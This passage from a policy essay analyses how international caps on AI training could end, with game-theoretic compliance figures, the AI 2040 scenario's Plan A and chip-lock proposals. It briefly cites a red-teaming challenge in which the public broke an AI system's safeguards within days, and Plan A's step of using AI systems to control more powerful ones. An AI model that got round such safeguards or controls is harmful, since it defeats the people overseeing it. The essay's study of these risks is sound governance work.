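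However, actors could try to influence whether the condition for loosening the cap is met. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to put substantial effort into meeting it, whatever its purpose. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could try to prevent the condition from being met. If the limit could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, a government or activist group could cause one. The AI Risk Repository recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so one more attack might not look unusual. If the condition required a particular country to join the international project, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing.

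Even a test conducted in good faith can give the wrong result. Finke describes an experiment in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded in single cases, but none succeeded in all ten cases. When the researchers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a cap had depended on the first result, governments might have raised the limit just before learning that the system was not robust.

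The incentive to prepare can also return as the test for ending the cap comes closer to being met. If the test is a list of ten research problems and researchers have solved nine, companies will start preparing for the tenth to be solved. Those working on it will be the first to know how close they are. A fixed date at least gives every company the same warning, whereas a laboratory that is about to satisfy the test could order chips months before its competitors knew there was a reason to.

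Progress on safety could weaken compliance. Suppose that, in Gan's example, research makes racing no more dangerous than complying, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent in every case. Then C stays at 2.5, but T rises to 3.7 and R to 1.9. The continuation probability needed for compliance becomes 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, about twice as high as before. Countries that had held back from racing out of fear would have less reason to do so, just as the condition for ending the cap was close to being met. A collapse would also do less harm then, since racing would leave each side 0.6 a period worse off than compliance, instead of 1.5. So there is less reason to worry about preparation for an end that comes because AI has become safe, provided that it really has.

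### Raising the limit together

Plan A is meant to avoid a single end to the cap by raising the limit in steps. In the scenario, the world first pauses all new training runs while the United States and China negotiate. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling on capabilities that rises over time. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate and time, and everyone in the world can use the resulting models, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people, the countries pause again and have those systems work on controlling more powerful ones.

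The pause ends around 2040, when AI systems that humans have come to trust take over some government functions, such as control of nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards. Scott Alexander writes that the authors chose this timing for narrative flow, and that if the trusted systems asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. An actor that took the plan seriously would still prepare for the years around 2040, even though the date is an estimate and not an expiry date.

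The authors build an end into the plan because they expect any agreement to have one. Alexander lists the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. The authors also consider a longer halt, which they call Plan S. They think its best versions assume that the deal will end and use the time to prepare a safe way to resume. They recommend Plan S to people who expect the agreement to be stable, and Plan A to people who expect it to be unstable and think that building more capable AI early is safe and helpful.

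Small, frequent increases in the cap weaken the temptation to break out, because a country that exceeds a ceiling due to rise in a few months gains only a short lead. If the shorter lead reduced T from 3.2 to 2.8, the continuation probability needed for compliance would fall from 0.32 to 0.17. The increases have to be small, because a large one would be worth preparing for, just as the end of the cap would be. This approach would work least well during the mid-2030s pause, when no increase would be due for several years and a secret violation would bring a longer lead.

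Somebody would also have to decide when to raise the ceiling and by how much. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the scenario's plan has almost no procedures for this. In an episode it cites from 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. The critic argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes, and that governments would hesitate to make themselves so vulnerable to a rival without knowing how they would settle disagreements. The critic also doubts that the missing rules can be added later, because a procedure that suited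 Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that even if governments had to improvise case by case, the transparency in Plan A would significantly improve on the present situation. He may be right, but this doesn't answer the part of the objection about how the cap ends. Without rules, any dispute about the ceiling could end the agreement. With four serious disputes a year, the agreement would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving the year if each dispute had a 5 per cent chance of ending it. If each had a 25 per cent chance, the agreement's chance of surviving would fall to 32 per cent, which is right at the threshold for compliance.

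Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the two governments disagree about who should end up ahead, they will bring that disagreement to every decision about the cap. Each increase would be a small renegotiation, and a country with more chips in reserve would have less to lose if the talks broke down.

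### What happens when the parties disagree

These proposals differ most in what happens when the parties cannot agree, and that matters more than whether the treaty is called temporary or permanent.

| Terms | Result if the parties cannot agree | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Five years and a vote (Finke) | The cap ends | Anyone ready to race |
| Unlimited duration (Scher and colleagues) | The limit stays, and an unhappy state must withdraw | Supporters of the cap |
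| Relaxation condition | The limit stays until the test is met | Supporters of the cap |
| Joint increases (Plan A) | Leaders bargain, with no set rule | The side that can better afford a collapse |

If the cap continues by default, a company that has prepared for a race has to persuade a government to withdraw openly and accept the blame, whereas if the cap ends by default, it needs only to persuade one important government to block renewal. A default of continuing would therefore make the company's preparations less likely to benefit it, although they would still be legal. Harstad's proposal to keep old limits in force during climate negotiations uses the same principle.

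A fixed term can therefore create weaker incentives to prepare than an unlimited one. A five-year cap that continues unless both superpowers vote to end it gives companies less reason to prepare than a permanent cap that either can leave at four months' notice. Calling the five-year cap "temporary" might also make it easier to sign, for the reasons Koremenos gives. Even a "renewable" cap has a known last period if everyone expects it to lapse, and so does a "permanent" cap once a leading presidential candidate promises to withdraw.

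Even a good default changes only the chance that the cap ends. In the annual example, if the buyer bears the cost of holding chips, buying them a year early is profitable when the chance of renewal is below 75 per cent. If customers cover that cost, buying early is profitable whenever renewal is less than certain. No clause about duration can make renewal certain, so to remove the remaining incentive, an agreement would have to reduce what the chips are worth after the cap ends.

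Scher and colleagues mention one barrier to withdrawal that would do this, though they leave it out of their draft. Factories would build locks into all new AI chips so that the chips worked only while several countries kept approving their use. If a country left, the others could stop approving its chips. Unlike the mutual destruction of data centres in Plan A, this would not require a frightened government to order an attack. It would also work if the agreement collapsed completely, since rivals in a race would have no reason to keep each other's chips running. Engineers might find a way around the locks, and chips made before the agreement would not have them. Governments may also be unwilling to let a rival switch off hardware their economies depend on. But a company would have little reason to stockpile chips for a race if they were likely to stop working when the race began.
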